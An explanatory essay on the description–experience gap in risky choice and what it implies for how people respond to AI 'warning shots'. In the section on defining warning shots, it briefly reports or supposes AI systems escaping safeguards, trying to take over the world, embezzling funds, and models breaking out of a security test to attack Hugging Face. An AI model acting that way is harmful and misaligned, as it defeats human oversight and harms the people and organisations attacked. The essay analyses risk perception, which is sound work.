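# Risks learned by description and by experience, and what the difference implies for AI warning shots

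## Two ways of learning about a rare danger, and what an AI warning shot is

People learn about dangers either from warnings, statistics and news reports or by living through events. Psychologists call a choice based on stated outcomes and probabilities a *decision from description*, and a choice based on outcomes the chooser has encountered one at a time, without stated probabilities, a *decision from experience*. The two kinds of choice tend to differ systematically when rare events are involved, a difference called the *description–experience gap*. This gap matters for AI because nobody has experienced the catastrophes that some researchers expect from advanced systems, and whether the public and governments act beforehand may depend on how they learn about the danger.

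Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave students at the Technion in Haifa a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise nothing. Each point was worth about two US cents. Twenty-five students read the odds on a screen, and 64% of them took the sure loss. Another 25 saw only two buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see what came up before picking one to play for money. Of these, 28% took the sure loss.

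The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Someone who counts points at face value will prefer the sure loss if the weight *w* they give to losing 32 satisfies 32*w* > 3, so that *w* is above roughly 9.4%. Most of the button-pressers therefore chose as if the probability of the large loss were below 9.4%, when it was 10%. The readers' choice required no exaggerated weight. Another of the experiment's six problems, which offered a sure loss of 3 or an 80% chance of losing 4, gives better evidence of exaggeration. The rare event is the 20% chance of losing nothing, and gambling makes sense only if that chance gets a weight above 25%. Among students who read the odds, 72% gambled, compared with 44% of those who pressed buttons. A taste for risk in the face of losses could produce the same choice, so the case rests on the pattern across all six problems, in each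 of which the rare event had less influence on the students who pressed buttons.

Researchers in this field infer "weight" from people's choices. *As-if underweighting* means choosing as if a rare event were less likely than it is, whatever the person believes, and overweighting is the reverse. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, stress that the benchmark is the event's true probability, not the frequency the person happened to see. A student who never drew the loss of 32 and then gambled therefore counts as underweighting it, even if the student reasoned perfectly from the draws. Hertwig and colleagues set the limit for "rare" at 20%, which they called somewhat arbitrary.

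### Three laboratory set-ups

*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) describes three ways experimenters have used the two buttons. In the *sampling* set-up, the one described above, draws are free and only the final choice counts towards the person's earnings. With *partial feedback*, every press counts, and the person sees only what the pressed button paid. Earning and learning then conflict, because finding out about a doubtful button means risking a loss on it. *Full feedback* is the same except that the screen also shows the *forgone payoff*, which is what the other button would have paid.

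Hertwig and colleagues used free sampling to test whether repeated choice caused the underweighting found in earlier experiments with feedback, where people chose hundreds of times. They took their six problems from one of those experiments and removed the repeated paid choices. The percentages were much the same, with a correlation of .93 between the two sets of results, so learning from outcomes was enough to produce underweighting.

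The set-ups are still not interchangeable, because people play safe more often with partial feedback than with full feedback. Hertwig and Erev suggest that the *hot-stove effect* may explain this. One bad outcome makes a person avoid an option, so they miss later outcomes that could correct their bad impression of it. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, and so never finds out that most stoves are cold. Full feedback removes the problem because the person still sees what the avoided button pays.

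Ordinary life mostly resembles partial feedback. A government that allows the release of an AI system sees what follows, but not what would have happened if it had refused. An AI catastrophe fits none of the three set-ups well, because a society may have no second round after the worst outcomes, whereas a student who loses 32 points can press the button again. Without a second round, nobody can learn how often those outcomes happen by living through them.

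### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff sort people by whether they have a description of a risk, experience of it, both or neither. Their example is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. A first-time parent who reads that 2 to 16 in every 10,000 children have a fever-related seizure after the injection has only a description, and will tend to give the risk too much weight. A doctor who ignores the statistics and relies on years of giving injections has only experience. That doctor has probably never seen such a seizure and will tend to give the risk too little weight, although a doctor who has just seen one may temporarily give it too much.

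The prediction is less clear for people who have both description and experience. Hertwig and Wulff read the evidence as showing that experience often outweighs description, but that a warning has more influence if it comes before a run of safe experience than if it comes after. Researchers in Wuhan had neither description nor experience when the first reports of a new disease reached them. They had no valid way to classify cases and no record to consult. Research on the gap doesn't cover that situation, in which people resort to analogy, such as asking whether the disease is more like a cold or more like the MERS coronavirus.

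Hertwig and Wulff acknowledge that all of this extrapolates from small gambles, but they offer a suggestive example from outside the laboratory. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and South Koreans learned to carry on with their daily routines. The same public responded quickly and forcefully to COVID-19, probably because a botched response to MERS in 2015 had frightened the country. Experience had made people less worried about missiles and more worried about epidemics. South Korea differs from other countries in many ways, so the comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

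The public knows about AI catastrophe only through descriptions, but there are plenty of them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), which argues that talk of future catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms, collects headlines such as "AI could 'kill all humans' within next decade, researchers warn". If the laboratory pattern carried over directly, readers of such headlines would give the danger too much weight.

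The tendency to overweight a rare outcome when its odds are stated may not carry over directly to AI. The description of a gamble includes the odds, but the headline names only an outcome. There are also no agreed odds to include. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that experts disagree by orders of magnitude even about when advanced AI will arrive. A weaker effect is still possible. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people judged an event more likely after merely imagining it, and research suggesting that a general warning seems more probable once someone breaks it down into specific harms. A specialist who thinks that no past events are similar enough to count is closer to having neither description nor experience.

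Meanwhile, people have a great deal of mostly uneventful experience with AI products. Even the strange episodes stop alarming people. The essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, recalls how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, threatened its users, who knew that it could not carry out the threats. People set its words to music and made memes of them. If users treat such episodes as evidence about AI in general, their experience will probably outweigh descriptions of a catastrophe, and they will discount it.

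Safe sessions with a chatbot are poor evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe, because the systems that worry researchers are more capable than the ones most people have used. In terms of the experiments, the safe sessions are draws from a different button. Whether people keep the two buttons apart is an open question, and the standard experiments cannot settle it because nearly all of them keep the odds behind each button fixed. So description alone points towards too much alarm and everyday experience towards too little, and the theory does not determine how the two effects balance out.

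### What counts as a warning shot

A small disaster, or a large one narrowly avoided, would change what the public has experienced. People who work on AI risk call such an event a *warning shot*. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with first using the term in the field, in 2019. Writers have since used it in conflicting ways, especially on whether anyone has to get hurt.

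Definitions of a warning shot differ in how much harm they require. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in 2023, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about worse ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes something smaller, a limited disaster that serves as a "Chernobyl moment". AISafety.info records both a narrow sense, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death, and a broad one, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern. An AI system that tried to break out of its safeguards and was caught in time would count only in the broad sense. Gwern rules harm out, on the grounds that if something bad had happened, people would call it a shot or a disaster. Of the encyclopedia entry and Gwern's definition, only the entry would count an AI attack that killed millions, and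 only Gwern's would count a foiled escape.

Related terms add to the confusion. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists several and says that people use them inconsistently. A *warning sign* is any event that raises concern about an existential risk, whether or not it causes harm. A *fire alarm* creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. A *Sputnik moment* spurs a country to change course, especially when it sees that a competitor has a technology it lacks. An alarming demonstration of AI could be a Sputnik moment that prompts a government to build faster.

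Other definitions depend on whether an event changes people's minds. In an online discussion that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo opened in March 2020, the proposed test was whether an event would change the minds of more than half of those who then doubted or dismissed existential risk from AI, such as an AI system trying to take over the world and getting as far as North Korea. One participant objected that this bar was too high and that COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that it made sense to consider events that would convince perhaps 10% of sceptics, which might include lesser failures such as AI systems embezzling funds. He also accepted that a series of minor events could have the same effect as a single large one.

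Grading events by the share of sceptics they convince is explicit, but it is open to Gwern's main complaint, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who promise to worry once they see a warning shot are in effect promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. The same event can seem a warning shot to one person and an easily patched bug to another. Reactions to the events of July 2026 differed in this way. OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face, with limited immediate consequences, and many people called it a warning shot, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, drew a different lesson, about how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

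If a warning shot must convince people by definition, it makes no sense to ask whether warning shots convince people. A more useful definition is an event short of catastrophe that draws attention to extreme AI risk and might prompt preventive action. This includes both limited disasters and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. It also lets researchers study events that governments ignored alongside those that led to treaties. The definition is still partly circular, because drawing attention is itself an effect on people, so researchers should measure attention separately from belief and policy.

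### What taking a risk seriously can mean

Taking a risk seriously can mean thinking it likely, giving it weight when making a choice, or, for a government, putting it ahead of other business. Polls mostly measure beliefs and worries, laboratory gambles record choices, and histories of disasters record what governments did. These three meanings are easy to confuse, and a small experiment shows why that is a mistake.

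Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 Technion students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, with full feedback. In the second half, the students also estimated, after each choice, the chance that the next round would bring the large loss. Their estimates averaged 27%. At that rate the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, far more than the sure loss, yet they gambled in 80% of those rounds. Averaging across students does not explain the mismatch, because 15 of the 24 both overestimated the chance of the large loss and underweighted it in their choices.

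After a loss, the students' beliefs and choices even moved in opposite directions. They judged another loss less likely than they did after a round without one (18% against 28%), but over the whole experiment they also gambled less often (in 56% of rounds against 77%). Belief and choice were still related, since in most rounds the students with higher estimates tended to gamble less. The stakes were also tiny, with the large loss worth under four US cents. Still, the experiment shows that *judged probability*, how likely a person says an event is, can differ from the weight the event gets in that person's choices. Someone who gives a pollster a high probability of AI catastrophe may behave as if it were close to zero. People could also become more cautious after an incident even as the probabilities they state fall.

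*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) observes that greater concern about AI does not necessarily change policy, and cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. Administrative rules sometimes keep a risk from becoming a political priority. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the British government's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Some forecasts now put novel risks from advanced AI well above that likelihood, but the two-year limit would still exclude an AI disaster expected in five years, even if a minister were convinced it was coming.

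## Why limited experience hides rare events

The students who chose between buttons in Haifa could press them as often as they liked, but most soon stopped. *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2011) gives a median of 15 draws, or about seven from each button. So few draws often miss a rare outcome. If an event has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, 59% (0.9^5) of people who try the button five times will see only zeros. The other button loses them 3 points every time, so they will prefer the gamble, even though it loses 3.2 points on average.

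The remaining 41% see at least one loss, which makes losses look more common than they are. Even one loss in five draws is a rate of 20%, twice the true one, and this group sees losses 24% of the time on average. The observed rate still averages 10% across everyone, but in samples this small most people see too few losses and a minority see too many. Psychologists call the difference between an event's rate in a sample and its true probability *sampling error*. In the Haifa experiment, 44% of the samples did not contain the rare event, and 78% of the students saw it less often than its probability would suggest.

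The rarer an event is, the more experience it takes to see it even once. If the event has probability p on each trial, an even chance of seeing it at least once takes log 0.5 / log(1 − p) trials, which is roughly 0.7/p when p is small. Hertwig and Wulff apply this to the seizures that sometimes follow the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. At 2 seizures per 10,000 children, a doctor must give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one, and 23,024 doses to have a 99% chance. A doctor giving ten doses a week would take nearly seven years to reach the first number and 44 to reach the second.

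Stopping early can be reasonable. Small samples exaggerate the difference between options, which makes choosing easier. Hertwig's example is a choice between a 76% chance of $26 and a 55% chance of $48. The second is worth $6.64 more on average, but after five draws from each, the expected gap between the two observed averages is $10.98. In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated pairs of gambles, choosing after a single draw from each picked the better one about 60% of the time. That rose to 78% with five draws and 95% with a hundred. Someone making many small choices loses little by stopping at five, but stopping that early is dangerous when one of the missed outcomes is ruinous.

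### What a long safe record is worth

Nearly 800,000 people live in the "red zone" around Mount Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to move. The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most of them have never seen an eruption. Hertwig and Wulff use *Laplace's rule of succession* to illustrate how the danger may look to these residents. Under this rule, after n safe trials in a row, the probability that the next one will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has lived there for 20 years has had about 7,305 safe days, so the probability of a safe tomorrow is 7,306/7,307, or more than 99.9%.

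The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A danger with rate p produces n safe trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so a long run of safe trials makes high rates implausible. Averaging the chance of one more safe trial over all the rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives Laplace's fraction. The same calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials will all be safe, which is 50% for the resident's next 20 years. A resident who considers only whether today is safe can be almost certain each time and not notice that the same evidence implies an even chance of an eruption within 20 years.

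Neither number is a serious forecast. John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule, as Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession*. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives the event a 50% chance of happening on the first trial, so it usually overestimates dangers that have never occurred. Starting from a lower probability, based on comparable cases, would do better. The result also depends on how one divides up time. If the resident counts the past 20 years as one safe trial instead of 7,305 daily ones, the chance that the next 20 will be quiet rises from a half to two thirds. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, suggest a modified rule for events spread over time.

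One can judge a safe record without Laplace's starting assumption by asking which rates would have made it unlikely. If Vesuvius had a 14% chance of erupting each year, 20 years without an eruption would happen less than 5% of the time, but if the chance were 0.5% a year, they would happen 90% of the time. Twenty quiet years are therefore good evidence against frequent eruptions but almost no evidence against an eruption every couple of centuries.

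A safe record is good evidence when it is long compared with the expected gap between events, the trials are alike, and any failures would have been recorded. Hertwig mentions the Ariane 4 rocket, which succeeded in 113 of 116 launches. Those launches were similar enough to count together, and nobody could have overlooked a failure, so 97% is a reasonable estimate of the rocket's reliability.

The residents' record falls short on the first two counts. Twenty years is short compared with the roughly 2,000 since Pompeii was destroyed, and Hertwig quotes the volcanologist Michael Sheridan as saying the probability of another violent eruption rises every year. Geologists have a longer record, which includes a Bronze Age eruption that devastated an area where at least three million people now live, but the residents can learn about that eruption only by description.

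### Weighted probabilities and remembered cases

Sampling error explains why people may never encounter a rare event, but not why people who read the odds give rare events too much weight, or why people can keep neglecting a danger they have encountered many times. Psychologists explain these two cases with different formal models.

*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from 1979, deals with choices from description. It replaces each stated probability p with a decision weight w(p). In the 1992 version, the weight for a loss is

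w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The same formula applies to gains, with a slightly different exponent. If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 for losses, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The formula gives the 10% chance of losing 32 points a weight of about 0.17. This is well above the 0.094 needed to favour the sure loss, which fits the fact that most people who read the odds chose it.

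The leading models of choices from experience have no weighting function and often no probabilities. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition at the Technion in which research teams tried to predict how people would choose. For described gambles, the best model was a version of prospect theory. In all the leading models for gambles learned by experience, people recall about five past outcomes from each option and tend to pick the option that did better in that sample.

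On this account, more experience does not necessarily make people more careful. Suppose someone has pressed the risky button 100 times and suffered ten losses. If they recall five of those presses at random, there is a 58% chance that none of the five was a loss. That is almost the same as the chance that a beginner who has pressed the button only five times has seen no losses. When the presses they recall include no loss, they choose as if losses did not happen, even though they may know that losses happen and could give a good estimate of how often.

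Other models replace the recalled cases with a running score. In the version that Hertwig describes, the person starts each option at zero and updates it after every draw:

new score = (1 − ω) × old score + ω × latest outcome

Here ω = (1/t)^φ, where t is the number of draws so far. If φ is 1, the score is the plain average of all outcomes so far. If φ is below 1, recent outcomes count for more. With φ at 0.5, a loss on the last of ten draws gets 32% of the weight in the final score, and a loss on the fifth gets about 5%. A plain average would give each 10%. Since a rare event usually hasn't happened recently, it usually gets too little weight.

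*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a "wavy" pattern in people's choices, in which sensitivity to a rare event falls for a few trials after it occurs and peaks 12 to 15 trials later. The running-score models predict instead that people will be most cautious immediately after a loss. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* also reports that models that sample past cases at random have predicted choices better than models based on weighted averages.

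To predict how people will respond to the risk of an AI catastrophe, prospect theory needs a stated probability, and the models of memory need past cases. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so people have to draw on experiences they consider similar. Hertwig and Erev call this *contingent sampling*, and give the example of firefighters who use their memories of similar fires to predict how a fire will behave. They admit that "similar" is a fuzzy term. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as similar to other software will remember crashes and updates, while someone who compares it to nuclear weapons or new diseases will remember something worse. The theory doesn't predict which comparison people will make, and its prediction of how cautious they will be depends on that comparison.

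### Why one bad outcome can cause too much caution

Small samples make most people too bold about rare losses, but learning from experience can also make people too timid. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) traced the hot-stove effect to the habit of repeating whatever has worked. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop choosing it, so their bad impression lasts. They argued that this biases learning against risky and novel options. Organisations that learn this way will seem risk-averse even if nobody in them dislikes risk.

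People can form biased impressions of an option even if they only partly avoid it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, imagines an option whose payoffs follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one. Everyone tries it twice. Those with a positive average try it ten more times, and the rest only once more. Ten more outcomes will shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17, but one more will shrink a first average of −1 only to −0.67. Although everyone processes what they saw correctly, their average impression is −0.14, and 59% of them have a negative impression of an option that is worth exactly zero.

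An ideal reasoner, or Bayesian learner, starts with a range of plausible values, revises it by the rules of probability, and allows for having a small sample. Denrell proved that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average. But most of them still end up underestimating the option if good early results lead to larger samples and both the payoffs and the initial beliefs follow bell curves.

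Rare disasters do not follow a bell curve, so the average loss rate people observe can exceed the true rate even when most people have never seen a loss. In an invented case, an option has a 1% chance of a loss each time someone tries it. Everyone tries it five times, anyone who has had a loss by then stops for good, and everyone else tries it ten more times. In the end, 86% of people have never seen a loss, but the average of everyone's observed loss rates is about 1.6%, because those who stopped each saw a rate of at least 20%. A minority who have had losses can therefore be too cautious while everyone else is complacent.

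If a government bans an AI system from hospitals after an early accident, it loses the experience that would show whether later versions are safer. The resulting bias against the system should be weaker if other countries keep using it and publish their results, because the government can then see how it performs. Denrell and March found that slower learning and less reliable memory also reduce this kind of bias, but they make learners stick longer with options that really are bad. That delay could be very harmful with a technology whose worst failures cannot be undone.

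### Four obstacles to applying the theory to AI

Unlike the fixed odds behind a laboratory button, the danger from AI may rise as systems become more capable, so a quiet start could be very misleading. Suppose the risk of a serious AI disaster is 0.1% a month for six months and doubles every six months after that. The chance of getting through the first two years without a disaster is 91%. The chance of a disaster in the following two years is 78%, because the monthly risk reaches 12.8% by the end of them. Laplace's rule, applied to the 24 quiet months, would put that chance at only 49%, even though its estimate for the next month alone would be far too high.

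Similarly, Hertwig and Wulff point out that nearly all young smokers have the same reassuring experience, because deaths from lung cancer come decades later and rise steeply with age. Nobody knows how the danger from AI will change over time, and the early record describes systems that people have stopped using. If developers learn to make systems safe faster than they make them powerful, the danger could even fall, and the early record would then make AI look more dangerous than it had become.

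A second difficulty is that nobody can experience an extinction and learn from it. *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 2010) calls a danger that has never occurred a "contemplated" risk if people are aware of it and a "virgin" risk if they are not. Most such dangers would become experienced risks the first time they occurred. But an extinction can never be among someone's five remembered cases, and nobody can become too cautious after suffering one.

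Some researchers think this also distorts the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some past period and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, and humanity survives in only five of the other 50. That leaves people to study the past in 55 histories, and they find an eruption in five of them, or 9%. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If such an eruption always killed everyone, anyone studying the past would find none, however likely it had been. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical records as a guide to events that would certainly cause extinction.

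Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that humanity's survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. If they were common, humanity would probably not have lasted this long, so people who find that it has should already lean towards a low rate. Thomas shows that, if the history is long enough, this cancels the undercount and leaves the observed frequency as a fair guide. Thomas imagines a Martian watching the Earth from safety, who could have seen humanity die out but saw it survive. The Martian would estimate the danger from the observed frequency, and a human with the same facts has no reason to disagree. Thomas acknowledges that one step in the argument, about how people should reason before they know who they are, is controversial.

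Thomas's reply is strongest for eruptions and asteroids, which have very long records. People have only a few years' experience of advanced AI, and whichever side of the dispute is right, a record that short can rule out only high rates of disaster. Ćirković and colleagues add that the distant past generally holds little information about dangers that people create.

When an event has no agreed probability, researchers lack the benchmark for underweighting that an experimenter sets in the laboratory. Hertwig draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated probabilities that people can calculate, as with a fair die, from those they can estimate by counting past cases, as with rocket launches. Knight put unique events in a third category because they can't be validly grouped with others. Hertwig's example is the American government's decision to let the bank Lehman Brothers collapse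 in 2008, for which the government had no reasonable set of similar past events.

The probability of an AI catastrophe, like that of Lehman Brothers' collapse, is harder to estimate from past cases than the probability of a failed rocket launch. A public that ignored the danger would be badly underweighting it if the true probability were one in ten, but might be giving it about the right weight if it were one in a billion. Researchers therefore cannot show that people underweight the danger just by observing that they are calm. They can still compare people who have learned about the same risk in different ways, or the same people before and after an incident, because neither comparison requires knowing the true probability.

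Finally, societies decide about AI collectively, whereas each student in the experiments chose alone. Pooling experience can solve the sampling problem. If 1,000 doctors each give 100 doses of the vaccine, about 980 of them will never see a seizure, but a registry of all their reports will contain about 20. Voting without pooling works much less well. If 1,000 people each try the opening gamble five times and vote for the button that gave them better results, about 590 will have seen no losses and will vote for the gamble, so the worse option wins. If they had pooled their 5,000 draws, they would have found about 500 losses and could have worked out that the gamble loses more on average than the sure loss.

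Reports of AI failures could work like the doctors' registry when the harms are frequent and small. They cannot do so for extinction, because all the contributors live in the same world. Public experience of AI is also less independent than the votes in the example. A widely reported incident reaches millions of people at once, so a whole country can rely on a single draw.

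## Laboratory gambles: how large the gap is and what causes it

Until the early 2000s, psychologists who studied risky choices nearly always told people the odds. Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) searched for experiments offering a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with the same expected value. They found 20 studies containing 226 such choices, all decisions from description, according to Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*. The standard evidence that people overweight rare events therefore came from people who had only read about those events.

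### The founding experiments

In an experiment published in 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had participants choose repeatedly between two buttons without telling them the odds. Participants saw what each choice paid. One button always paid 3, and the other paid 4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Across all rounds, participants chose the riskier button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same gamble to participants in 1979, 20% took it. The gap could be explained by people underweighting the 20% chance of getting nothing when they learn from experience, but Barron and Erev's participants also chose many times, while Kahneman and Tversky's chose once. Hertwig and colleagues removed this second difference by letting participants sample the options freely before making a single choice.

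They borrowed the method from Weber, Shafir and Blais, whose participants took a median of 17 draws before choosing. Weber's team also compared people with animals, which can learn about risks only by experience. People who also had to learn this way behaved much like the animals, while people who read the odds chose quite differently.

In the six problems of the Haifa experiment, students picked the option containing the rare event at these rates:

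| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chosen after reading the odds | Chosen after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
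| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference for the 20% chance of winning 4 could easily have been random variation. Students who learned from experience gambled more when the rare event was bad and less when it was good, as people would if they neglected the rare event in both cases.

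Their choices also depended heavily on which outcomes they happened to see. Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble with the loss of 32, 12 saw that loss less often than expected from its probability, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) gambled. That is not far from the 36% of readers who gambled, although a sample of 13 is too small to be conclusive.

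### How large the gap is

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined the original data from nearly every experiment that had used free sampling, with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The median person took 20 draws before choosing, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never appeared.

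The simpler of two measures of the gap counts how often people pick the option that would appeal to someone who neglects the rare event. People who sampled did so 9.7 percentage points more often than people who read the odds. The other measure counts how often choices match the predictions of prospect theory, under its usual assumption that people overweight small probabilities. Choices from experience matched 13.4 percentage points less often than choices from description. The gap ran in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets on the simpler measure and in 29 of 35 on the other. There were slight signs that journals had favoured positive results, but correcting for this did not change the conclusion.

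The gap varied greatly with the type of problem. When one option was safe, it was about 20 points on either measure. When both options were risky, it was 2.1 points on the simpler measure and 7.5 on the other. Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both options include a rare event, the effects of neglecting each can cancel out. Also, overweighting and underweighting rare events led to the same choice in 40% of problems with two risky options, so those problems could not have revealed a gap. The same was true of 13% of problems with a safe option.

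The gap also depended on how rare the event was. In problems with a safe option, it was 23.5 points on the simpler measure when the rare event had a probability of 15% or less, and 17.1 points when the event was more common. The gap shrank somewhat as people worked through a series of problems.

Experiments with partial feedback, the set-up closest to ordinary life, produced larger average gaps of 21.4 and 18.6 points on the two measures. But most of the problems in these experiments had a safe option, and when the problems were similar, the two set-ups produced similar gaps.

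A government deciding whether to approve a powerful AI system may see waiting as safe, in which case its choice resembles the problems in the experiments with a gap of about 20 points. If it thinks waiting also carries a small chance of disaster, perhaps because a less careful country would build the system first, it is choosing between two risks, and the experiments give much less reason to expect description and experience to lead to different decisions.

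### Whether people neglect what they have seen

Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the Haifa data and concluded that the apparent underweighting was "driven almost entirely by a tendency to undersample low-probability events", as Hau and colleagues quote them. Students who never drew the loss of 32 had no reason to avoid the gamble.

Fox and Hadar applied prospect theory, with its standard settings, to the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true probabilities. They reported that the theory then predicted 69% of individual choices. Hau and colleagues got 67% when they repeated the calculation, and could reach 69% only by swapping two of the theory's parameters. Either way, a theory in which people overweight rare events could account for about two thirds of the choices that seemed to show them underweighting such events.

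Researchers agree that sampling error contributes to the gap, but disagree about whether any gap remains once people have seen rare events as often as their probabilities predict. Hau and colleagues found that more draws removed about half of the gap. They first repeated the Haifa experiment with 44 psychology students in Basel, who took a median of 11 draws. In half of the cases the students never saw the rare event, and the average gap was 27 points. When the researchers paid a new group ten times as much, the median rose to 33 draws and the gap fell to 13 points. When they required 100 draws, the gap was 14.8 points.

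Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) made the samples match the odds exactly and still found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 points in two experiments. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) instead gave each reader the frequencies that another participant had drawn, and found a gap of only 4.8 points. Their method probably makes the gap look smaller. If the first person never drew a rare win of 32, the reader chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and both people will take the 3 whatever they think about rare events.

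Wulff and colleagues collected 11 results from experiments that had reduced or removed sampling error. The gaps ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. That is higher than the 9.7 points for free sampling as a whole, but these experiments mostly used problems with a safe option, for which the usual gap is about 20 points. The higher average is therefore not evidence that removing sampling error widens the gap.

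They also searched their own data for decisions in which people had, by luck, seen roughly the right frequencies. They found 3,681, about 9% of the total, and the gap was still there. It appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of these decisions to analyse separately. Sampling error is therefore a major cause of the gap, but probably not the only one.

If a gap remains when people have sampled accurately, it could arise because readers exaggerate rare events, even if the people who sampled weight them correctly. Wulff and colleagues found some support for this possibility. Among people who had seen every possible outcome, 66% of choices went to the option with the better average in their sample, while only 55% of readers' choices went to the option with the higher expected value. Someone who compares averages weights each outcome by its observed frequency. If the same were true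 of AI, people with long and representative experience of a system could be judging its risks about right while readers of warnings worried too much, provided that experience included the rare failures.

The order of the draws might also matter. In Haifa, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, which suggested that students gave too much weight to recent outcomes. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern across many experiments in which people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. They favor the explanation that people stop once one option looks clearly better, so the last draws tend to match the choice. They point out that stopping this way cannot by itself cause underweighting.

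Barron and Yechiam's experiment is the hardest evidence to explain by a lack of information alone. Students overestimated the chance of a large loss and gambled anyway. After 100 rounds of full feedback, few of them can have been unaware of the loss. The models in which people recall only about five past cases would explain why they still gambled.

### Testing four causes in one experiment

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the possible causes in one experiment. They gave 198 people at the University of Nottingham gambles based on virtual decks of cards in two colours. In the gambles with rare events, one colour paid £16 and the other nothing. One group read the percentage of each colour. A second group turned over all 40 cards in the deck, knew they had seen the whole deck, and could see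 a record of the cards on screen when choosing. They had the same information as the first group, but in a different form.

The remaining groups isolated other causes. One saw all 40 cards but had no record to consult, which tested the effect of memory. Another had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, which tested whether uncertainty about the odds puts people off. The last group chose under the same conditions but saw only 18 cards, so the proportions they saw could not match the true ones.

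The overall gap was 9.35 points in the 2020 working-paper version, close to the average that Wulff and colleagues had found. The researchers then compared groups that differed in only one respect. Seeing the rare colour too seldom was the only cause that made a statistically significant difference on its own. Each of the others moved choices in the expected direction, and with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. It therefore supports Fox and Hadar on the main cause but doesn't show that the others have no effect.

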